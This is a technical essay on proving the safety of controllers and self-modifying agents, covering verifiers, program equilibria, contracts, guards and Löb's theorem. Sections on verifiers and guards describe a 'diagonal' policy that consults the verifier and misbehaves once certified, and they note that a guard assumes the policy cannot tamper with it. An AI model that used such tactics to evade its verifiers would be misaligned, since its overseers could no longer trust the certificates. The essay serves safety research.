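Full self-simulation is possible if the result may arrive late. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, considers a universe made up of an environment with finitely many states and a computer whose memory can grow without limit. The universe changes deterministically, by a computable rule, and the computer can run any program on data that it reads from the environment. Let $g(\Delta t, w_0, n_0)$ be the joint state of environment and computer after a time $\Delta t$, if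 they start in states $w_0$ and $n_0$. Wolpert proves that for every $\Delta t$ there is a program $n^*$ that halts for every $w_0$ and outputs

$$g(\Delta t, w_0, n^*).$$

This output includes the computer's own state at time $\Delta t$. The recursion theorem gives $n^*$ because $g$ takes the program's text as an input.

Wolpert also proves that the computer always finishes after the time $\Delta t$ it is simulating, provided the environment has more than one possible state. If the computer had finished by then, its memory at $\Delta t$ would hold an encoding of both the environment's state and that same memory, so the memory's contents would be longer than themselves. The delay makes the result compatible with all three limits, because the memory can grow, the simulation doesn't have to finish before the moment it describes, and the output describes a past state.

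Some ways of meeting the definition are nearly trivial, and Wolpert calls them cheating. In one, the computer copies $w_0$ and then counts until $\Delta t$. Afterwards it computes the environment's state at $\Delta t$, and its own state at that time is known because it was only counting. A more elaborate version computes a sequence of states, but while it computes the state at one moment, the universe moves on to the next.

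A late self-simulation might help investigators reconstruct how a controller behaved before a spill, but it can't help the controller choose an action in time. The construction also needs the complete initial state of the environment as input. Wolpert considers a further requirement, that nothing in the environment affects the computer after an early step, to exclude a computer that waits and looks. A valve controller that reads the level at every step doesn't meet this requirement.

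### Simulating the policy from outside

The delay affects only self-simulation. A verifier with more memory and speed than the policy's computer can hold the policy's complete state and simulate each step before the policy takes it.

Suppose the tank's levels, inflows and outflows are whole numbers and the controller has 20 bits of changeable memory. The 11 safe levels and $2^{20}$ memory states give about 11.5 million combinations, each with three possible inflows. A laptop can follow every transition from the permitted starting states. If none leads above 10, the policy will always be safe, even if its code is hard to understand. With one kilobyte of changeable memory, the controller would have $2^{8192}$ memory states. The verifier could still replay any single run, but to cover all of them it would need a shorter argument, such as the two sums for the careful rule.

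The diagonal policy, which runs the verifier on itself and shuts the valve if the verdict is "safe", is harmless if it has too little memory to run the verifier or if the period that the certificate covers ends before the run finishes. If the verifier needs $10^{12}$ instructions and the controller can spare $10^6$ per time step, the run takes a million time steps. If the certificate covers only the first 100,000, the policy follows the careful rule throughout that period, and the verifier can correctly certify it. The difference in speed does not protect a certificate with no end date, because the policy can keep running the verifier until it finishes.

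If the policy has the same resources as the verifier, it can run the verifier to the end, and the diagonal argument applies again. So a verifier that is right about every policy of a given size and duration must need more resources than some of those policies have available. Upgrading the controller's computer can therefore remove the basis for a guarantee even if nobody changes the verifier.

A policy that can call the verifier over a network needs hardly any computing power of its own, because it only has to send its text and read the reply. To simulate this policy, the verifier would have to simulate its own reply, which leads back to $T = T + c$. A sound verifier with a time limit would give up and withhold the certificate. Keeping the verdict from the policy restores the verifier's advantage. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about predictors in general: if an agent does the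 opposite of any prediction it hears, an accurate predictor can't share its prediction. A gatekeeper's verdicts may be hard to keep secret, since a policy can often tell whether an action was approved by watching whether it took effect.

### Grounded simulation

When two programs must each predict the other, they can't both have the larger computing budget. Game theorists study this situation in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. The interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) discusses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player either takes 1 unit for itself or gives 3 to the other. Selfish players both take, although they would both be better off if both gave. One early solution was a program that gives if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise takes, but a single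 extra space in one copy makes both take. Programs that simulate each other don't need matching text, but a naive pair would call each other forever.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this with grounded simulation. With a small probability $e$, the program takes a default action, which here is to give. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. If both players submit this program, the number $N$ of nested calls satisfies

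$$P(N = k) = (1-e)^k e, \qquad E[N] = \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

At $e = 0.05$ the mean number of calls is 19. The chain ends with probability 1, but no fixed number of calls is always enough. The chance of needing 100 or more is about 0.6 percent, and the chance of needing 270 or more is just under one in a million. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists potentially long run times as one of the method's weaknesses, and the rules of one tournament that Filan entered disqualified any program that ran too long. A controller with a hard deadline has to treat overruns as a further source of error.

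Two grounded programs always give to each other, because every chain of simulations ends in giving and each level copies the level below. Neither has to interpret the other's code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this makes the method usable against programs that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. Oesterheld (2022) also shows, in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, that a grounded program forms a cooperative equilibrium with a program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate.

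The price is that a grounded program gives with probability $e$ even to a program that always takes. If the other program gives with probability $q$, its expected payoff is

$$3\bigl(e + (1-e)q\bigr) + (1-q).$$

At $e = 0.05$ this rises from 1.15 when $q = 0$ to 3 when $q = 1$, so exploiting the default isn't worthwhile. Lowering $e$ to 0.01 reduces the error but raises the mean number of calls to 99.

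A safety application would need a harmless default. A valve program that opens the valve by default would waste some water on its forced choices, but one that shuts it by default could cause a spill. The default can also matter far more often than $e$ suggests. If the default in the game were "take", two grounded programs would take every time, and their simulations would be just as accurate. Simulation makes the levels agree, but it doesn't show that the action they agree on is good.

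Grounding gives a definite result even for a program that does the opposite of what it simulates. Suppose a valve program opens the valve without simulating anything with probability $e$, and otherwise simulates a copy of itself and does the opposite. Its probability $p$ of shutting the valve satisfies $p = (1-e)(1-p)$, so $p \approx 0.487$ at $e = 0.05$. The copy has exactly the same probabilities as the program, although the program does the opposite of the copy every time it runs one.

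The method breaks down when a program has to simulate two others. Each call produces $2 - 2e$ new calls on average, or 1.9 at $e = 0.05$, so the calls tend to multiply. If one random draw decides between the default and simulating both, the chance that the process ever stops is $e/(1-e)$, about 5 percent. Cooper and colleagues fix this with a random sequence that all the programs share. A program's depth $T$ is the number of entries before the first one below $e$. At depth 0 the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, on copies of the sequence with one or more initial entries removed, which puts them at smaller depths. A simulated program has no information about how many levels lie above it, so it can't detect that it is a simulation.

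The depth again averages 19 at $e = 0.05$. With three programs and $T = 19$, running the procedure as written takes about 275 billion calls, only 57 of them distinct, so a practical version would have to store its results. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this design halt against each other with probability 1. Halting against programs of other designs depends on further conditions.

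## Sound summaries of the agent's own behaviour

A controller with one kilobyte of memory has too many states for a verifier to follow one by one, but a proof may not need to follow each state. The two sums that certify the careful valve rule also certify any other program that opens the valve fully above level 8. A stated bound of this kind on a component's behaviour is called a contract, and other proofs may use it in place of the component's code. Contracts are usually short, so an agent without room for a full copy of itself can still store a contract about itself.

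### What makes a summary sound

Using a bound in place of code is a case of sound abstraction, which Dalrymple and colleagues define in a footnote. The detailed system has a set of states $X$ and dynamics $f : X \to \Delta(X)$. The simpler system has its own states $\hat{X}$ and dynamics $g : \hat{X} \to \Delta(\hat{X})$. A relation $\alpha : X \to \mathcal{P}(\hat{X})$ links the two by giving, for each detailed state, the set of simpler states that describe it. The simpler system is a sound abstraction if

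$$f \circ \alpha \;\preceq\; \alpha \circ g.$$

The types fit only if composition runs from left to right, so $f$ acts first on the left-hand side. Any description obtainable by taking a step in the detailed system and then describing the result must also be obtainable by describing first and then taking a step in the simpler system.

Without the probabilities, the condition is an inclusion between sets. Let $F(x)$ be the set of states that can follow $x$, and $G(\hat{x})$ the set that can follow $\hat{x}$. Then for every $x$,

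$$\bigcup_{x' \in F(x)} \alpha(x') \;\subseteq\; \bigcup_{\hat{x} \in \alpha(x)} G(\hat{x}).$$

For the tank, a detailed state consists of the water level and the contents of the controller's memory. The simpler state is the level alone, and $G$ allows every next level consistent with both the contract and the inflow bound.

If the inclusion holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps. So if the simpler system can never reach a spill, and the description of every real spill counts as a spill, the real tank can't spill either. Extra behaviours in the simpler system can only make the proof harder. At worst, the verifier finds a spill that the real controller would never cause and fails to certify a safe policy.

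A missing behaviour is more serious. Suppose the valve in the summary releases 3 units at every level above 8, but the program sometimes releases only 1 to save water. With an inflow of 2 and a release of 1, the level rises from 9.5 to 10.5. The proof's conclusion is then false for the tank, even though the proof is correct for the summary.

This works only if safety is a claim about everything the system might do. If a specification instead requires that something stays possible, for example that an operator can always drain the tank, extra behaviours in the summary could make a false claim look true. The summary would then have to include only behaviours the agent can actually produce.

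A summary like this is nondeterministic, meaning it gives a set of permitted behaviours without assigning them probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. The world model would contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which might be random, and the verifier would have to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

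The same treatment works for a policy, as long as the set isn't replaced with a probability distribution. If a contract permits outflows between 2 and 3, a policy that always releases exactly 2 satisfies it, and the level then doesn't fall at the maximum inflow. Assuming that outflows are uniformly distributed would miss this case, because the average outflow would be 2.5 and the level would tend to fall even at the maximum inflow.

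### A contract for the valve

Suppose the contract requires the policy to release at least 2 units whenever the level is at least 7. As before, the inflow $d$ is at most 2. Let the level $x$ be at most 9.

- If $x < 7$, the next level is at most $x + 2$, which is below 9 even with the valve shut.
- If $7 \le x \le 9$, the next level is at most $x + 2 - 2 = x$, which is at most 9.

By induction, a level that starts at or below 9 never exceeds 9.

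The proof applies to every policy that satisfies the contract, and its length doesn't depend on the size of the policy. Because the contract constrains the outflow, the proof still holds if the program is replaced by another that satisfies the contract. It also holds under hardware faults if the contract is still satisfied, but reading the code establishes the contract only for a chip that runs the code correctly.

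The careful rule violates this contract because it leaves the valve shut at level 7.5, and from there the level can rise to 9.5. The tank's capacity is 10, so this is harmless. A policy can therefore violate a contract and still be safe.

A weaker contract is a coarser summary of the policy, and it may no longer rule out a spill. If the threshold moves from 7 to 8, a policy may keep the valve shut at 7.9 and let the level reach 9.9. The level is no longer bounded by 9, but the same two-case argument, with 8 and 10 in place of 7 and 9, still rules out a spill. If the threshold moves to 9, the level can go from 8.9 to 10.9 and that argument fails. If the threshold stays at 7 but the required outflow drops from 2 to 1.9, the level can rise by 0.1 per step, and a tank that starts at 9 passes 10 on the eleventh step. A contract can also be too coarse in time. If the outflow only has to average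 2 over every three steps, the policy may release 0, then 3, then 3, and a tank at level 9 reaches 11 before the valve opens.

A controller that always opens the valve fully at 7 or above satisfies all of these contracts and never causes a spill. A failed proof therefore means either that the policy is unsafe or that the summary leaves out too much, but it doesn't show which.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that did nothing unsafe in 1,000 sampled runs on the Car2D benchmark. However, an analysis that over-approximates the set of reachable states found a possible violation after three steps. The researchers couldn't tell whether the flagged regions were rare real behaviours or artefacts of the approximation. Instead of settling the question, they changed the policy's action in 39 cells of the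 grid into which the controller divides its inputs. Their method took 42 seconds to do this, and the repaired controller passed. When such changes are quick to make, changing the policy is probably a better use of effort than finding out whether the alarm was false.

### Contracts that assume each other

The tank proof relies on a bound on the inflow, which the policy doesn't control. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes this dependence explicit by attaching an assumption about the environment to each component's guarantee. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts of the form $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle\, C\, \langle\!\langle G \rangle\!\rangle$, where component $C$ may assume $A$ and must guarantee $G$, both at all time steps. If the pipes physically can't carry more than 2 units, the assumption holds whatever the valve does,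 and it is easy to combine with the policy's guarantee.

It is less obvious what to do when the environment's contract also assumes the agent's. Suppose a surge of more than 2 units can jam the valve, and water above level 9 floods a sensor that makes the upstream pump run at double speed. The contracts are now:

- in each step, the valve releases at least 2 units if the level is at least 7, provided that no earlier inflow exceeded 2;
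- in each step, the pump delivers at most 2 units, provided that the level has not exceeded 9 by the start of that step.

Each contract assumes what the other helps to guarantee, but the conclusion is still valid, by induction on the steps. Before the first step, the level is at or below 9 by assumption and there have been no inflows. If the level has stayed at or below 9 and no inflow so far has exceeded 2, both provisos hold, so both components meet their guarantees in the next step. The two-case proof then gives a next level of at most 9.

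Without the delay, the argument leads to a false conclusion. Suppose the valve's contract is that, at level 7 or above, it releases at least 2 if the inflow *in the same step* is at most 2, and the pump's is that it delivers at most 2 if the outflow in the same step is at least 2. Each contract guarantees what the other assumes, so the argument would conclude that both guarantees always hold. But at level 8, an outflow of 0 and an inflow of 4 satisfy both contracts because both assumptions are false, and the level rises to 12.

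*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an even smaller example. Two processes control the variables $c$ and $d$, which both start at 0. One repeatedly copies $d$ into $c$, and the other copies $c$ into $d$. The first process guarantees that $c$ is always 0 if $d$ is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Circular reasoning from these guarantees correctly shows that both variables stay at 0. But the first process also guarantees that $c$ will eventually be 1 if $d$ will eventually be 1, and the second again guarantees the reverse. The same reasoning would then imply that both variables eventually reach 1, which they never do.

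A process can break "always 0" only at a particular moment, so there is a first violation to rule out, whereas "eventually 1" can fail without there being a moment when it fails. In formal methods, a safety property is one that can become false only through a violation at some instant. "The level never passes 9" is a safety property, but "the operators will eventually fix the leak" is not. Circular reasoning is simplest when the assumptions are safety properties.

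If a contract is only "$E$ implies $M$", where $E$ is the assumption about the environment and $M$ is the system's guarantee, the system can break $M$ first and still satisfy the contract over the whole run if the environment later breaks $E$. Abadi and Lamport therefore require $M$ to stay true for at least one step longer than $E$. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) instead includes time in the invariants, which provides an order for the induction without requiring a fixed order among the components.

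Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, prove a circular rule for two processes that take turns, where each process's guarantee assumes the other's. Suppose both guarantees have held so far and the first process moves next. Its move can't break the second process's guarantee, which restricts only the second process's own moves. The first process's assumption therefore still holds, so the first process must keep its own guarantee. The rule requires the two guarantees to describe different processes. If both were the same statement $M$, the premises would reduce to "if $M$, then $M$", which is true of any statement, so the rule would prove any statement. For the same reason, a proof that the agent keeps a contract is worthless if it assumes that the agent keeps that contract.

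According to Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, a compositional circular assume-guarantee rule that never proves anything false must leave some true properties of the combined system unproved. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) show that several published rules are incomplete in this way. A safety guarantee can tolerate this kind of failure, and a verifier can often avoid it by adding detail to the contracts.

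### Establishing the contract by proof

The tank theorem assumes that the policy keeps the contract, so someone still has to prove that it does. Rice's theorem rules out a method that can check this for every program, but a solver can often check it for a neural network of fixed size.

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, did this for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Let $C_{\text{safe}}$ be the highest acceptable concentration in the blood, $f(c)$ the dose chosen at concentration $c$, and $\mathrm{peak}(D)$ the highest concentration that a dose $D$ would produce by itself. The contract is

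$$c + \mathrm{peak}(f(c)) \le C_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{whenever } 0 \le c \le C_{\text{safe}}.$$

A proof in Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, shows that any non-negative dosing function with this property keeps the concentration at or below $C_{\text{safe}}$ for all time. The proof is by induction on the number of doses. It assumes that doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, so that the drug already present is declining and adds at most $c$. An automated solver called Marabou then checks that the actual network, which has five inputs and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, satisfies the contract. The Rocq proof covers behaviour over time without referring to neurons, which leaves Marabou to check only the network itself.

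The theorem's total includes only the doses the controller gives, so it omits any drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug affects the first dose. The same induction should cover this drug if it is also declining. Rocq accepts the solver's answer as an axiom, without a certificate to check, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the whole proof. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on synthetic data and didn't evaluate how well it treats patients. The contract doesn't ensure effective treatment either, since giving no drug at all would satisfy it.

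The method also works for other drugs and in other proof assistants. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, 2026) gives a generic proof of safety over unlimited time, for a system with a neural controller, in four provers. Contracts also reduce the work of verifying updates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the complete system need not be verified again when a learned component is updated, if the new version meets the same contracts and interface obligations. In the tank example, a monthly update would require checking the valve contract again but not repeating the proof about the water.

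### Enforcing or estimating it

A guard can enforce the contract without any analysis of the policy. Whenever the level is at least 7 and the policy proposes an outflow below 2, the guard raises the outflow to 2. This works even for the diagonal policy, which shuts the valve once the verifier has certified it, because the guard reopens the valve. The proof then assumes that the guard, the gauge and the valve work and that the policy cannot tamper with them.

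Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer this approach. They call the guaranteed safe AI proposals speculative and argue that guards can give strong assurance for a whole system while assuming little about its AI components. The main difficulty they identify is that a guard has to perceive the situation. A float gauge can measure a water level, but a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning.

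A guard can also act too late. Suppose the valve can open by only 1 unit per step, and the guard blocks an action only if the next level could exceed 10. At level 8 with the valve shut, the next level is at most 10, so the guard does nothing. At level 10 the valve can open only to 1, and the level can still rise to 11. Kresse and colleagues make the same point about a car that is already going too fast to brake before an obstacle. Their repair method therefore searches backwards from a predicted violation for an earlier step at which a different action would have helped. Both a guard and anyone writing a contract for a slow valve need the result of a similar calculation.

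The remaining option is to estimate from observation how often the policy breaks the contract. A thousand independent runs without a violation support, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3 percent per run. The unrepaired Car2D controller had such a record. Even small failure rates add up over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is instead the contract's failure rate per step, then with $\epsilon = 0.001$ this bound is only 0.37 after 1,000 steps. It requires the failure probability to be at most $\epsilon$ at each step, whatever has happened before. If that is true only on average over possible histories, the general bound is $1 - n\epsilon$, which here is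 zero.

Estimates also depend on where the data came from. Delgrange describes a delivery robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. An error estimate from the corridor doesn't cover the shortcut, which the policy takes because of what it has learned. Delgrange proposes updating the estimates as the policy changes and marking poorly explored regions as uncertified, but this is a research proposal without measurements.

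### When keeping the contract depends on the verifier

Proving things about the code is hardest when the policy consults the verifier to meet its contract. Suppose the valve program must release at least 2 units when the level is 7 or above, unless the verifier has proved that a smaller outflow is safe. The bound on the outflow now has exceptions, and the proof about the level has to cover them.

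If the program checks only whether the next level could exceed 9, we can prove that the checking routine does this arithmetic correctly, and the induction works as before. But if it checks whether the level will *ever* exceed 9, which is circular, the outer proof needs the general principle that whatever the verifier proves is true.

Induction over time doesn't establish that principle. In the circular contracts for the valve and the pump, each assumption was about steps already completed. A theorem that the verifier proves at noon may be about every step after noon, so nothing that has happened by noon makes it true. An outer proof in a stronger formal system may be able to establish the principle. But when an agent checks its own future conduct, the outer proof uses the verifier's own system. That system would have to prove that its own proofs are sound, and Löb's theorem limits when it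 can do that.

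## Why a prover cannot vouch for its own proofs

Anyone who relies on a proof assumes that the formal system behind it proves only true statements. Mathematicians assume this about ordinary arithmetic without much worry. But a program that relies on its own future proofs would have to derive the assumption inside the system it uses. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that the program can derive "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

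### Provability as a statement of arithmetic

Let $S$ be Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, or a consistent extension of it whose proofs a computer can check. We write $S \vdash P$ if $S$ has a proof of the statement $P$. This is a claim about $S$, but Kurt Gödel found a way to express it in $S$. A proof is a finite text, so we can encode it as a number, and $S$ can express the property of being the code of a valid proof of $P$.

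The notation $\Box P$ stands for the sentence that some number encodes an $S$-proof of $P$. Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI Safety* that this differs from $S \vdash P$. $\Box P$ can appear as a line in an $S$-proof, whereas $S \vdash P$ is our own assertion that a proof of $P$ exists.

Three facts about $\Box$, called the derivability conditions, are enough for everything that follows:

- **D1.** If $S \vdash P$, then $S \vdash \Box P$.
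- **D2.** $S \vdash \Box(P \to Q) \to (\Box P \to \Box Q)$.
- **D3.** $S \vdash \Box P \to \Box\Box P$.

D1 holds because checking a finished proof is a finite calculation, and $S$ can reproduce any finite calculation. D2 holds because a proof of $P \to Q$ followed by a proof of $P$ gives a proof of $Q$, and $S$ can prove that this always works. D3 is D1 proved within $S$.

None of these conditions lets us infer $P$ from $\Box P$. That inference needs the soundness schema, which is the claim $\Box P \to P$ for each statement $P$. If $S$ proves only truths, all these claims are true. Löb's theorem is about which of them $S$ can prove.

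### Löb's theorem

The theorem is that if $S \vdash \Box P \to P$, then $S \vdash P$.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this limit with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If $S$ could prove the seemingly harmless claim "if $S$ proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it would also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

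The proof of Löb's theorem needs a sentence that refers to its own provability. The diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what the recursion theorem does for programs, supplies a sentence $L$ with

$$S \vdash L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to P).$$

In words, $L$ is "if this sentence is provable, then $P$". Now assume that $S \vdash \Box P \to P$. Then $S$ proves each of these lines:

1. $L \to (\Box L \to P)$, which is one half of the equivalence above.
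2. $\Box\bigl(L \to (\Box L \to P)\bigr)$, by D1 from line 1.
3. $\Box L \to \Box(\Box L \to P)$, by D2 from line 2.
4. $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box P)$, by applying D2 to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$, which is D3.
6. $\Box L \to \Box P$, from lines 4 and 5.
7. $\Box L \to P$, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. $L$, because line 7 is the other side of the equivalence.
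9. $\Box L$, by D1 from line 8.
10. $P$, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for every $P$, true or false. Only line 7 uses the assumption, which turns "a proof of $L$ would give a proof of $P$" into "a proof of $L$ would make $P$ true". $L$ is equivalent to the second statement, so $S$ proves $L$, and $P$ follows.

The converse is trivial, since an implication whose conclusion is a theorem is itself a theorem. So $S$ proves $\Box P \to P$ for exactly those $P$ that it already proves, and the schema is unnecessary for them.

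Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where $P$ is a contradiction such as $0 = 1$, written $\bot$. The claim $\Box\bot \to \bot$ is equivalent to $\neg\Box\bot$, which states that $S$ has no proof of a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, if $S$ proves this, it also proves $\bot$. A consistent $S$ therefore can't prove its own consistency.

This also shows that restricting the schema to simple claims wouldn't help. "$10 < 9$" is about as simple as a claim about water levels can be, and the schema's instance for this false inequality implies that $S$ is consistent.

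### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to agents that build other agents. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves its goal. Such an agent can't approve a successor that follows the same rule, a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle.

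We can derive it with the water tank. Let $G$ be the goal that the level never passes 10. Monday's program $A$ acts only on $S$-proofs that its action leads to $G$. Tuesday's program $B$ has the same rule and the same system $S$, but it will have Tuesday's gauge readings and perhaps a faster processor, so $A$ can't predict what $B$ will do. $A$ can still read $B$'s code. Writing $b$ for the statement that $B$ takes a particular action, $A$ can prove

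$$b \to \Box(b \to G),$$

because $B$ takes the action only after finding the required proof. To approve $B$, however, $A$ needs $b \to G$ for every action $B$ might take, and the missing link is

$$\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G).$$

This is the soundness schema for $S$, which is also $A$'s system. By Löb's theorem, $S$ proves the link only if it proves $b \to G$. $A$ would therefore have to determine in advance whether each of $B$'s possible actions is safe, which removes most of the reason for having $B$ decide on Tuesday.

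Adding the missing links as axioms doesn't work either. Suppose $S$ contained the whole schema for its own proofs, including proofs that use the new axioms. One of the actions $b$ is to shut the valve for good. Löb's theorem would turn the link for that action into a proof that it leads to $G$, and $B$'s rule would then permit it. $S$ would also prove $0 = 1$ and everything else. (An implication such as $b \to G$ is also true if $B$ never takes the action, which causes a separate difficulty, the five-and-ten problem.)

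If $S$ proves only truths, then $B$ is as safe as $A$. An engineer who trusts $S$ can see this at once, but $A$ can't reach the same conclusion by its own rules. The obstacle is therefore not evidence that $B$ is dangerous.

The problem arises even without an upgrade, because an agent's later self is also a successor. Suppose $A$ wants to leave the valve shut overnight and decide in the morning what to do. If that decision could go wrong, $A$ must prove now that it won't. $A$ can't prove this just from the fact that it will act only on proofs.

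The argument applies only if the sole reason to expect safe behaviour from $B$ is that $B$ proves things before acting. If $B$ is another threshold rule, or if a guard holds it to the valve contract, $A$ can show directly that the level stays in bounds. The obstacle may also not apply to agents that don't insist on proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities, although he didn't show that such agents do approve their successors.

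### Successors that must use weaker systems

An agent can accept the proofs of a system weaker than its own. Let PA(0) be Peano Arithmetic, and let PA($n+1$) be PA($n$) plus the axioms "if PA($n$) proves $P$, then $P$", one for each $P$. Each system contains the soundness schema for the one below it, but not for itself.

*An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* shows the consequences in a betting game. In each round, a character called Quirrell hands the program in control another program, and the program in control either doubles down or takes its winnings. The program AI($n$) searches an enormous but finite list of theorems of PA($n$) and doubles down only if the list includes a theorem that the new program is safe. AI(7) will accept AI(6), because PA(7) can show that AI(6) accepts only what PA(6) proves safe, and that whatever PA(6) proves is true. The same reasoning fails if Quirrell hands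 AI(7) a copy of itself. Even if he offers AI(6), then AI(5) and so on, the winnings stop growing once AI(0) is in control.

For the tank, weekly updates over ten years would take about 520 approvals, so the engineers could start with PA(520). If the program counts each of its own later decisions as a handover and makes one per minute, ten years would require about 5.3 million levels. Each generation loses some theorems about which proof systems are sound, but the arithmetic of water levels stays the same, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. The last program can still verify a threshold rule, but it can't approve a successor that acts on PA(0)'s proofs.

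The chain has two more serious limitations. First, someone must set the number of handovers at the start. Second, a program can approve only replacements lower in the chain, so one that uses PA(7) can't approve one that uses PA(8), even if every logician consulted thinks the extra axioms are true. This is a problem for an agent that improves its mathematics, because it needs to move up the chain.

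### A verifier that approves later updates

In a guaranteed safe AI scheme, the same problem appears when the world model includes the verifier and the updates it will approve. Suppose the state of the tank system consists of the level, the installed valve program and the verifier $V$, which may install a new program every month. Let $\mathrm{Safe}(q)$ be the statement that if $V$ installs program $q$, the level never exceeds 10, whatever updates $V$ approves later. $V$ approves $q$ only if it finds an $S$-proof of $\mathrm{Safe}(q)$.

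To certify the program in use today, $V$ must show that every update it might later approve is safe. From its own code it can prove

$$V \text{ approves } q \;\to\; \Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(q),$$

and to go from there to $\mathrm{Safe}(q)$ it needs the soundness schema for $S$. So it withholds the certificate, even though nothing is wrong with the program or with $V$.

The engineers could make the certificate expire at the first update. The proof then works, but it leaves out some of the effects that Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to cover. The engineers could also restrict updates to rules of a certain form, such as those that open the valve fully above some level between 0 and 8. $V$ can prove that every such rule is safe without mentioning provability.

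A third possibility is a conditional certificate. $S$ can prove that *if* every statement of the form $\mathrm{Safe}(q)$ that it proves is true, then today's program is safe. People can then supply the premise, much as Moon and Varshney put a compiler in their trusted base. This is a small concession for people, since hardly anyone doubts that Peano Arithmetic is sound. It is a larger one if $V$ has to approve updates unattended, because $V$'s rule requires an unconditional proof. If $V$ accepted the premise as an axiom, the same problem would recur, since $V$ would then be reasoning in a stronger system that lacks its own soundness schema.

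### Provers with limited time

Real provers stop searching at some point, which changes the logic because a prover with a fixed limit can establish its own soundness up to that limit. Write $\Box_k P$ for the sentence that $P$ has an $S$-proof of at most $k$ symbols. For any particular $k$ and $P$, $S$ proves $\Box_k P \to P$. If a proof that short exists, then $S$ proves $P$. If none exists, $S$ can prove this by checking every text of up to $k$ symbols, and the implication follows.

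The difficulty is the number of texts to go through, about $10^{1699}$ with an alphabet of 50 symbols and a limit of 1,000. Shorter arguments may exist, but they can't always fit within the limit they are about. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a program that can be adapted to the tank. The program searches for a proof, at most $k$ symbols long, that it will keep the valve shut. If it finds one, it opens the valve, and otherwise it keeps the valve shut. If $S$ is sound, no such proof exists, because the program would find it and open the valve, making the proof's conclusion false. The search therefore fails and the valve stays shut. $S$ can prove that the valve stays shut, but only in more than $k$ symbols.

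Duclaux and colleagues relate this to the length of consistency proofs. Let $\mathrm{Con}_S(n)$ be the statement that no $S$-proof of at most $n$ symbols ends in a contradiction. $S$ proves this for each particular $n$, and Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least $n^{\epsilon}$ symbols, for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether about $n$ symbols are enough. A version of the descending chain could therefore still work in practice, with each program approving only successors with smaller search limits. The gap in limits between generations might be huge, as with the exhaustive check, or modest.

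One might hope to avoid the cost with a single short argument that covers all limits at once. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem closes off this route. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about a number $k$, and let $f(k)$ be a proof budget that grows fast enough. If

$$S \vdash \text{for all } k,\; \Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \to p(k),$$

then for some threshold $\hat{k}$,

$$S \vdash \text{for all } k > \hat{k},\; p(k).$$

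How fast $f(k)$ must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when it is encoded in $S$. Critch expects a constant factor for practical provers, in which case $f(k)$ must outgrow every fixed multiple of $\log k$.

His proof follows the ten lines above, with a length limit on each box. The self-referential sentence is now $\psi(k) \leftrightarrow (\Box_{g(k)}\psi(k) \to p(k))$, where $g$ grows faster than $\log k$ but slower than $f$. At the counterpart of line 8, there is a single fixed-length proof in $S$ that $\psi(k)$ holds for all large $k$. Applying it to a particular $k$ requires writing $k$ down, which takes about $\log k$ symbols. The resulting proof of $\psi(k)$ therefore fits within length $g(k)$ once $k is large enough, but may not fit for smaller $k$.

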